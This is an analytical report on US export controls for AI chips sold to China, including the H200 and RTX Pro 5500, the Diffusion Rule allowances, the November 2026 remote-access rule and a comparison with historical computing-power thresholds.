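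Nvidia appears to have chosen the new figure to fit the April limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Each memory chip on the card has a 32-bit connection that transfers 28 gigabits per second on each bit, so it supplies 32 × 28 / 8 = 112 gigabytes per second. The original card had sixteen of these chips. Twelve supply 1,344 gigabytes per second and thirteen would supply 1,456, so twelve was the most that Nvidia could keep without slowing the chips down.

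Whether the limit legally applied to gaming cards is less certain, because BIS did not publish its letters. Nvidia may have made the cut as a precaution. Nvidia took the same approach with the RTX Pro 6000D, a more expensive card for professional use. Reuters gave that card's memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, within 0.2 percent of the limit. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator told major companies in September 2025 to stop buying the card.

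### What the January 2026 rule changed

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. BIS's rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau.

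Exporters still need a license for every sale, and BIS can still refuse. Under the April 2025 criteria, a memory bandwidth threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second determined whether a chip needed a license. The threshold of 6,500 gigabytes per second determines how officials judge applications for chips that already need one.

The change to case-by-case review also applies only to exports from the United States, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out, so a shipment straight from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. So does a sale to a Chinese company's data center in a third country, such as an H200 for an Alibaba data center in Singapore.

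TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States before exporting it. A presidential proclamation that took effect the same day put a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips. The government therefore gets its share through an import duty, which probably avoids the constitutional problem that the 15 percent arrangement raised.

### The H200 and MI325X against the limits

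The Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips as examples. The table compares them with Nvidia's older H100 and newer B200, using the companies' published peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic. The percentages are shares of the limits.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 (75%) | 3,350 (52%) |
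| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 (75%) | 4,800 (74%) |
| MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 (99.6%) | 6,000 (92%) |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 (171%) | 8,000 (123%) |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor with faster memory. It is well below both limits. The MI325X determined where they are, since its TPP is only 81 points below 21,000. BIS seems to have rounded up AMD's figure. A TPP limit of 30,000 would also have excluded the B200, from Nvidia's much faster next generation, so officials chose close to the lowest number that would allow both named chips. They set the limits to fit existing products, much as their predecessors had set the 2022 thresholds to exclude the A100.

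BIS defines memory bandwidth as all the bandwidth between the chip and its working memory, whether the memory is in the same package or on the circuit board. But it excludes memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips if that bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. The April 2025 criteria also limited interconnect bandwidth, while the January rule only requires exporters to report it. On paper, a designer could therefore stay under 6,500 by moving memory behind the links to other chips, and only the rule's other conditions would prevent the sale.

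### The conditions

An applicant has to make nine certifications. BIS expected 100 extra applications a year and estimated the paperwork at 17 minutes each, or 28.3 hours in total. That estimate seems low given what an applicant has to supply.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and that making the chips for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The second requirement is hard to meet if read literally. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) and the newer Blackwell chips use closely related TSMC processes, and American companies want more Blackwell chips than Nvidia can supply. An exporter could meet the requirement easily with chips it had already made, but less easily with a new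 production run.

A volume cap limits shipments to China and Macau to 50 percent of those to American customers. BIS measures both in aggregate TPP, counting from the date the product first shipped commercially in the United States. Because the comparison is between identical chips, the TPP cancels out, and the cap allows one chip for China and Macau for every two sold to American customers. The cap rises only with further American sales, so it will grow slowly once American customers have moved on to newer chips.

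Other conditions concern the buyer. Military and weapons-related users may not receive the chips or use them over the internet. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers, and must list any remote users from China and six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights (a trained model's parameters) to anyone the license does not cover.

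Finally, an independent laboratory must test the chips, whereas exporters usually rate their own products. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each shipment and cannot have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the TPP, the two bandwidths and the amount of memory in the chip's package. It does not verify the conditions about customers and military use, for which the government has to rely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

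### Why a chip designed for the new limits would not qualify

After each earlier AI chip rule, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the thresholds. The January rule is meant to prevent this by covering only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it.

A B200 consists of two dies. A version with one die would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, below both limits. It would have a newer design and more rated arithmetic performance than the H200. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a single-die Blackwell chip for China. But such a chip was not on sale in the United States in January 2026, so applications for it would still face a presumption of denial.

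BIS states this condition in the rule's summary, but the regulatory text is less explicit. Under that text, the exporter reports how many units it has shipped to American customers and must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. The text gives no cutoff date, so a company might argue that a chip launched later in 2026 also qualifies.

The volume cap would still make that difficult. It limits exports to China to half the number of chips with the same specifications sold in the United States, so a chip made only for China could not be exported at all. A cut-down H200 would have a similar problem, because sales of the full H200 would not count toward its cap and American customers would have little reason to buy the weaker version. The cap does less to stop a chip that falls below the limits and that Americans want.

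### Arguments over the rule

In the rule, BIS presents the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI and says the conditions should keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Supporters in the administration also argued that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei if they could not buy from Nvidia, and that Huawei would use the income to catch up. The Defense Department made a similar case for the 1996 computer rule, when it wanted export earnings to pay for American research.

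Critics objected to the amount of computing power involved. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The second range is wide because it depends on how many chips China would buy and on how much American developers use 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips do much faster. It also assumes no volume cap, so it overstates what the January rule would allow.

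By May 2026 the US government had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. The licenses would therefore allow sales of up to about a million H200s, with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 billion. That is about five times the aggregate TPP of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by 2025, so the critics were right that the policy could release far more computing power than the one it replaced.

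### What reached China in 2026

China's government held back most of the chips that Washington had approved. Covington noted in January that Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

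In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up in August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

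Beijing directed companies to keep the rest of their allowance in Hong Kong, outside the mainland, so that domestic chipmakers would not lose the business. The American rule made Hong Kong one of the few places that could satisfy both governments. It is outside the mainland's customs area, but American export controls treat it as part of China, so an H200 sent there could get case-by-case review. Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run the chips.

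By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. The report cites an account from July that Chinese officials planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to use these for training, the use that had worried BIS most in 2022 and 2023, and to run finished models on Chinese processors.

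On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25 and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

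The $2.4 billion cannot cover most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since spread across all of them it would be only $4,000 each. An eight-chip H200 server sold in China for roughly 2 million yuan in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. This fits the reports of several companies with about 10,000 each, and suggests that Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sales.

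The evidence is mixed for both sides of the American debate. Beijing's restrictions support the view that H200 sales would have hurt Chinese chipmakers, because Chinese officials evidently thought so too. But the price of that eight-chip server had tripled to more than 6 million yuan by October 2026, which shows how strongly Chinese companies wanted the computing power that critics hoped to deny them.

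### The RTX Pro 5500

With the H200 mostly out of reach, Chinese companies turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in 2026. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* called it the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain. In September, China's industry ministry asked companies how many they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) interpreted the request as a sign that China might relax its import restrictions.

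By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) reports that the card has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many cores as the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so Nvidia has presumably slowed the new card's AI arithmetic to bring its TPP below 4,800, as it did for the RTX 5090 D.

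The card's status also seems to depend on its being a workstation product. If it uses the RTX 5090's die of about 750 square millimeters, a TPP just under 4,800 would give it a performance density of about 6.4. A data center chip with those figures would need a license under the October 2023 rule. The workstation card is exempt, even though companies that run some of China's largest data centers are ordering millions of them.

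Three million cards with a TPP of 4,800 each would equal about 900,000 H200s in total TPP, more than the stock waiting in Hong Kong. They would be less useful for training large models, because workstation cards lack the H200's fast links. Most of them are also unlikely to arrive soon. Nvidia expected to fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a report that the orders had doubled in value and that Nvidia could supply about 1 percent of them. At around $11,400 per card, that would be about 61,000 cards, equal in TPP to fewer than 19,000 H200s.

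## Limits on total computing power in 2025 and 2026

A threshold for a single chip does not limit how many chips a buyer may own or rent. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the total computing power that most countries and many companies could import. The government never enforced it. In November 2026, BIS adopted a much smaller total for the narrower purpose of restricting foreign data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

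### Why officials began to add chips together

BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 limits for destinations where it thought military and intelligence services could use even a few advanced chips. Buyers in most other countries could import any number of the same chips without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the Diffusion Rule, gives two reasons for changing the earlier export controls. First, Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries that the controls did not cover. Second, training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so building such clusters abroad increased the risk that someone would steal a model or divert it to China. This second risk depends on the number of chips, since 100,000 H100s in Brazil might be able to train a leading model but a hundred could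 not.

Aggregate TPP measures total computing power by adding up the TPP of every chip. A data center with 1,000 H100s and 500 of Nvidia's newer B200s has an aggregate TPP of 33.8 million, with 15.8 million from the H100s and 18 million from the B200s. The sum allows comparisons between different generations of chips. But it doesn't account for how the chips are connected, so 10,000 chips in one building count the same as 10,000 spread over ten cities. In the 1990s, exporters rated each computer separately, which left clusters uncounted.

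### The allowances in the Diffusion Rule

The rule required a license to export chips at the stricter control level to anywhere in the world, with different terms for three groups of countries. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy these chips without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. License applications for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All remaining countries got a fixed allowance.

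The table converts the main allowances into numbers of chips, using a TPP of 15,832 for the H100. The last column uses 60,000 for the GB300, a later Nvidia chip. That figure is implied by the conversions in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), published for CSIS.

| Allowance | Aggregate TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 |
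| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The country and company figures are totals for all chips installed, not yearly quotas. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allowance, and deny them after that. A country's allowance could double if its government gave the United States security assurances.

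A "validated" company came from outside the 18 partner countries and had passed a security review. Its chips did not count toward a country's allowance, and it got a separate allowance in each country where it operated. This gave companies a strong reason to apply for validation. By 2027, one validated company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unvalidated buyers there combined.

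Small orders did not count toward the country's allowance either. Thirty unrelated buyers, each using the full small-order allowance, could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's three-year allowance. Exporters had to report these sales to BIS, but the rule set no overall limit on them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that the country limit also did not apply to chips below the per-chip thresholds, such as the H20.

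Companies from the United States and the partner countries could get a worldwide authorization, which set limits as percentages instead of fixed totals. A company with this authorization could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, with at most 7 percent in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, well above Malaysia's own allowance. These limits grew with the company, so officials did not need forecasts to set them.

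### A forecast written into the rule

BIS based the quarterly allowances for validated companies on a forecast. It wrote that it had analyzed how large a cluster was needed to train the largest AI models and how fast such clusters would grow over the next three years. It then set each allowance at about the size needed 12 months earlier.

The forecast can be partly inferred from the allowances. If the allowances lag by a year, the one for early 2026 is the size of cluster that BIS thought a leading developer needed in early 2025, about 120,000 H100s. The allowance for early 2027 is the corresponding estimate for early 2026, about 320,000 H100s. BIS therefore expected the largest training clusters to grow about 2.7 times between early 2025 and early 2026.

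Officials seem to have set the company allowances in H100s and then converted them to TPP. Each allowance is a round number of chips multiplied by 15,825, which is very close to the H100's rating. The allowance rises by 20,000 H100s each quarter in 2025 and by 50,000 each quarter in 2026. It stays the same throughout 2027, so it would have fallen further behind the leading clusters that year unless BIS changed the rule.

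The country allowance did not grow. Harithas objected that the number of chips it permitted would fall as chips improved, from about 50,000 H100s to 21,987 B200s and then to 13,192 GB300s. He cited an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, which would halve the number again by about 2027.

This is right about the number of chips but could mislead readers about computing power. Measured by TPP, 13,192 GB300s have as much computing power as 50,000 H100s and take up less space. The country would have fallen behind because leading developers were building larger clusters. On BIS's implied forecast, the country allowance was 42 percent of a leading cluster in early 2025 and 16 percent a year later.

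Harithas also criticized the rule on diplomatic grounds. It gave the same allowance to India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, and left out NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. He thought some of these countries might respond by building AI industries that depended less on the United States. BIS was asking even friendly governments that had no dispute with Washington to stay about a year behind the frontier.

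### Twenty-two months on the books

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply. A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler one. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026. None of the allowances ever limited a sale, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

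Because the text remained in the regulations, it was unclear, according to Morrison Foerster, whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance were still valid. There was also confusion about whether chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China required a license. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, though administration officials disputed that the gap existed. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that these sales required a license wherever the subsidiary was located.

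### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent computing power. In January 2009, BIS had advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Malaysian company could buy thousands of H100s and rent them all to a Chinese AI developer that could not import even one.

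The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but now considers who will use them remotely. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, loosely describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concluded that BIS had narrowed its 2009 position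 without entirely abandoning it.

If a data center finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive and starts to provide more than the limit, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

The limit could apply to each customer separately or to all of them together. Suppose a data center rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Each customer has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one part of its preamble and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate from the rest.

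**Linked data centers.** To keep operators from avoiding the limit by dividing their chips between buildings, BIS also adds up the computing power of data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to Chinese customers have 12.7 million TPP together and exceed the limit, though neither does alone. If the sites are not linked, each has its own limit. Separate limits make sense for training, which needs constant communication between chips, but less sense for running finished models, because a company can easily send different users' requests to different sites.

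The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online store. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance, which runs large recommender systems but also develops language models. It may be hard to enforce, because a customer can switch the same chips from one kind of work to the other without moving any hardware.

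The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The license requirement applies to any quantity. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Brazilian university could have bought 100 H100s as a small order, with only a notice to BIS. Its supplier now needs a license. A buyer in Switzerland, by contrast, no longer faces the prospect of a national allowance.

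BIS uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, an executive order requires the change and the two terms refer to the same thing. The rule is not limited to AI that surpasses human intelligence.

### How many chips reach the limit

The number of chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed |
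|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it applies to smaller and smaller installations as chips improve. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and three racks are enough to exceed the limit. If chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, a single rack will do so less than three years after the GB300.

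The fall from 334 chips to 201 overstates the progress for some kinds of work. Much of the GB300's higher TPP comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them.

BIS says in general terms that it aims to control a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. Whether 12,000,000 TPP is enough depends on the model. DeepSeek could still have trained V3 with 757 H800s, just below the limit, but the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

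Training a model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced systems, 10²⁶ operations, would take more than eleven years within the limit if the chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's. The limit is therefore far below what a leading developer needs for a large new model, though a company could get more computing power for smaller projects by renting from several unlinked data centers.

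Running a model takes much less computing power. Eight H200s have enough memory to hold V3, and their combined TPP is only about 1 percent of the limit. The ability to run an advanced model therefore cannot explain why officials chose 12,000,000 instead of a much lower number. They may have considered how many users a Chinese company could serve, or based the limit on 200 GB300s, whose combined TPP is exactly 12,000,000. They may also have just chosen a convenient round number.

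The limit is strict compared with the Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, BIS wrote that 26,900,000 TPP a year for one buyer posed no significant national security risk, and the new limit is less than half of that. However, the small-order exception excluded companies headquartered in China, the main customers BIS had in mind in 2026.

### Early reactions

Lawyers concentrated on the unclear parts. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 limit and on how BIS adds data centers together. It also said that some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal could be contested. If BIS is right, some data center operators may already have broken the law by serving Chinese customers, despite the 2009 advice. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told its customers they could face lawsuits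 for serving Chinese clients.

The commercial effects seem to have been quick. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cited reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These reports cover less than three weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume once companies get licenses. SemiAnalysis also thought that Chinese developers might train their models in China and run them abroad.

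Whether they can do that depends partly on smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. As public evidence, they cite the value of China's reported server imports from Taiwan, which is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap could be innocent, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for most others. The new license requirement for Malaysia and Indonesia addresses this route, but the 12,000,000 limit does not, because a company that has smuggled chips into China has no need to rent them abroad.

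The limit also leaves out some computing power that Chinese companies can get legally. It covers only chips that meet the 2023 definitions, so a foreign data center full of workstation cards like the RTX Pro 5500 would probably be exempt if each card has a TPP below 4,800. The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not cover data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build one there and use it from China.

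## How long the thresholds lasted and how they were updated

By early December 2026, the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP had been in effect for just over two weeks. The table compares it with earlier thresholds, counting from the date each took effect, except for 195 MTOPS, which is counted from the agreement with Japan. For 1996 to 2000, the table gives the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3.

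| From | Measure | Number | Time until revision | What forced the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | CTP | 195 MTOPS | 2 years 8 months | Ordinary progress |
| February 1994 | CTP | 1,500 MTOPS | 1 year 11 months | Ordinary progress, new policy |
| January 1996 | CTP | 7,000 MTOPS | 3 years 6 months | Ordinary progress |
| August 1999 | CTP | 12,300 MTOPS | 7 months | Ordinary progress |
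| March 2000 | CTP | 20,000 MTOPS | 7 months | Ordinary progress |
| October 2000 | CTP | 28,000 MTOPS | 3 months | Ordinary progress, clustering |
| January 2001 | CTP | 85,000 MTOPS | 1 year 1 month | Ordinary progress, as forecast |
| March 2002 | CTP | 190,000 MTOPS | 4 years 2 months | Faults in the measure |
| April 2006 | APP | 0.75 weighted teraflops | About 5 years | Ordinary progress |
| October 2022 | TPP and interconnect bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 gigabytes per second | 1 year | Compliant chips |
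| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Still in force | |
| January 2025 | Aggregate TPP | 790,000,000 per country | Never enforced | Change of policy |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth | 1,400 gigabytes per second | 3 months | Change of policy |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes per second | Still in force | |
| November 2026 | Aggregate TPP | 12,000,000 | Still in force | |

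Ordinary progress in computing helped end seven of the eight MTOPS thresholds but has not yet ended any of those for AI chips. The April 2025 limit is counted as lasting three months, until the government promised to license the H20. The October 2023 thresholds have lasted more than three years, partly because officials dealt with the H20 by writing to companies instead of revising the rule.

A threshold can last a long time even if officials chose it badly. The 190,000 MTOPS limit lasted the longest of the eight thresholds, although it was based on a mistaken forecast about Itanium servers. When a threshold is too high, few exporters have a reason to ask for a change.

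### How fast the numbers grew

In its 2002 report, GAO counted seven revisions since 1993 and a "nearly thousandfold" increase in the threshold over eight years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the threshold doubled about every 9.6 months, much faster than computers were improving.

Nearly three of the ten doublings came in February 1994, when the government replaced the outdated 195 MTOPS limit with 1,500. From then until March 2002 the threshold doubled every 14 months on average, partly because officials allowed for more processors in each machine. They based the 12,300 limit of 1999 on a computer with eight processors and the 190,000 limit of 2002 on one with 32. Between those two limits the threshold rose more than fifteenfold, but the rating per processor rose only about fourfold, from 1,540 to 5,940 MTOPS.

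The growth rate for AI chips depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI found that TPP per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose from 4,992 (the A100, announced in May 2020) to 36,000 (the B200, announced in March 2024). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes other Epoch AI figures, puts growth in the world's total AI computing capacity at a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

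| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| MTOPS threshold, from GAO's "nearly thousandfold" | 9.6 months |
| MTOPS threshold, February 1994 to March 2002 | 14 months |
| Main APP threshold, 2006 to 2023 | 2.6 years |
| TPP of Nvidia's best chip, 2020 to 2024 | 16 months |
| TPP per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
| World AI computing capacity since 2022 | 7 months |
| TPP threshold of 4,800 since 2022 | No growth |

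Single AI chips are therefore improving at about the rate of computers in the 1990s, or more slowly after allowing for the B200's two dies. Total capacity is growing much faster because companies are buying more chips. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, the remaining factor of about 2.2 must come from higher spending. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that a limit on single chips leaves out most of the growth.

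### The A100 under three formulas

The A100 came out long after the government stopped using MTOPS, so it has no official CTP rating. The ratings below are calculated from Nvidia's published peak rates of 312 trillion 16-bit and 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

| Measure | Calculation | Rating | Threshold for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | 312 million million × 1/2, with or without the 0.75 discount | 117 to 156 million MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS (2002 to 2006) |
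| APP | 19.5 × 0.3 | 5.85 weighted teraflops | 29 weighted teraflops (October 2022) |
| TPP | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 4,800 (October 2022) |

The CTP result is a range because the formula discounts every arithmetic unit after the first, and the exporter could count the A100's 432 matrix arithmetic units separately or as one. Both figures omit the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which would add a little.

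The A100's performance is over 600 times the last MTOPS limit and 4 percent above the TPP limit, but far below the APP limit. It falls below the APP limit however the chip is classified, since even the 0.9 weight for vector processors would give it only 17.6 weighted teraflops.

CTP gives the most weight to arithmetic on short numbers, TPP gives it less, and APP gives it none. If the A100 had no 64-bit circuits, its CTP and TPP would stay the same, but its APP would fall to zero. If it had only its 64-bit circuits, its APP would stay the same, its TPP would fall to a quarter, and its CTP would fall to an eighth.

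This matters more with newer chips, because Nvidia has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic. The GB300 performs only a little over one trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of about 0.4. That is below the 2006 threshold and about a fifteenth of the A100's APP, even though the GB300 has twelve times the A100's TPP.

All three formulas give the A800 the same rating as the A100, because none of them counts memory or links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes both. A regulator could use a similar index, but exporters would find it harder to calculate, and officials would have to decide how much weight to give each property.

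### Presidential discretion

The President, or officials acting for him, decided every MTOPS increase. The advantage is that a president can act quickly and weigh military risk against trade and diplomacy.

Nobody outside the government can tell how the President weighed these factors. GAO pointed out that the report justifying the 2002 increase did not mention that the increase would give countries of concern access to computers they had struggled to build themselves. The report also did not mention that the United States could not monitor how many of its exported computers were used in places such as China. The H20 licenses of 2025 raised a different problem, since the government seems to have traded a security control for progress on tariffs.

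From 1997, Congress required a report and a waiting period before the thresholds could be raised, but an increase did not depend on the quality of the report. Each increase went ahead, although GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate.

### Review at fixed intervals

Regular reviews at least ensure that someone examines the threshold. Goodman and colleagues had wanted a review every twelve months, and from 1999 the administration promised one every six months.

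If performance doubles every eighteen months, hardware improves by 26 percent in six months, 59 percent in a year and 152 percent in two years. A two-year interval between reviews would therefore have been too long for the MTOPS limits, which usually had a margin much smaller than 152 percent. The six-month reviews kept up with hardware, but each one led to an increase in the limits, and they made officials depend on manufacturers' sales forecasts.

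The thresholds for AI chips have no fixed review schedule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls about once a year from October 2022, and that substantive updates stopped after December 2024. Even a yearly review would be slow to address new chips designed to comply with the rules, since Nvidia had samples of the H20 about three weeks after the rule it was designed to satisfy.

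### Indexes to sales and to the Top500

GAO's December 2000 report describes a proposal by Sandia National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, for an index based on sales, which would set the threshold by formula instead of an official's judgment. As Johnson explains it, every six months, or when industry petitioned, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to determine which American processors had gone into mass production in the previous 180 days. It would then set the threshold at a fixed multiple of the rating of one of those processors.

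Suppose the multiple is eight. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors were rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A 3,500-MTOPS chip would have given a threshold of 28,000, the level the President chose that month. A few months later, the new 6,100-MTOPS chip would have raised the threshold to 48,800 without anyone having to forecast which servers companies planned to sell.

Sandia also proposed requiring a manufacturer to sell 100, 500 or more units of a computer in the United States, and perhaps in allied countries, before exporting it to tier 2 or tier 3, to prove that it was an ordinary commercial product. Experts told GAO that the sales data might be unreliable, and a government official objected that the sales index had nothing to do with national security. That objection seems right, because strong sales don't make a computer less useful to a weapons designer, though they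 do affect whether the government can control it.

The government never adopted Sandia's index. The January 2026 rule for the H200 similarly limits a company's exports to China to half the number of chips it has sold to American customers. BIS wanted American buyers to be served first, while Sandia's index was meant to provide evidence that a product was too common to control.

The other proposal was to require a license for any computer powerful enough for the Top500 list, or for its top 250 or 100. Supporters liked that the list used a public benchmark that anyone could run. One or two new chips had suddenly changed the threshold under MTOPS, and supporters thought this would not happen with the list. The threshold would rise with the world's fastest machines and keep the number of controlled computers small.

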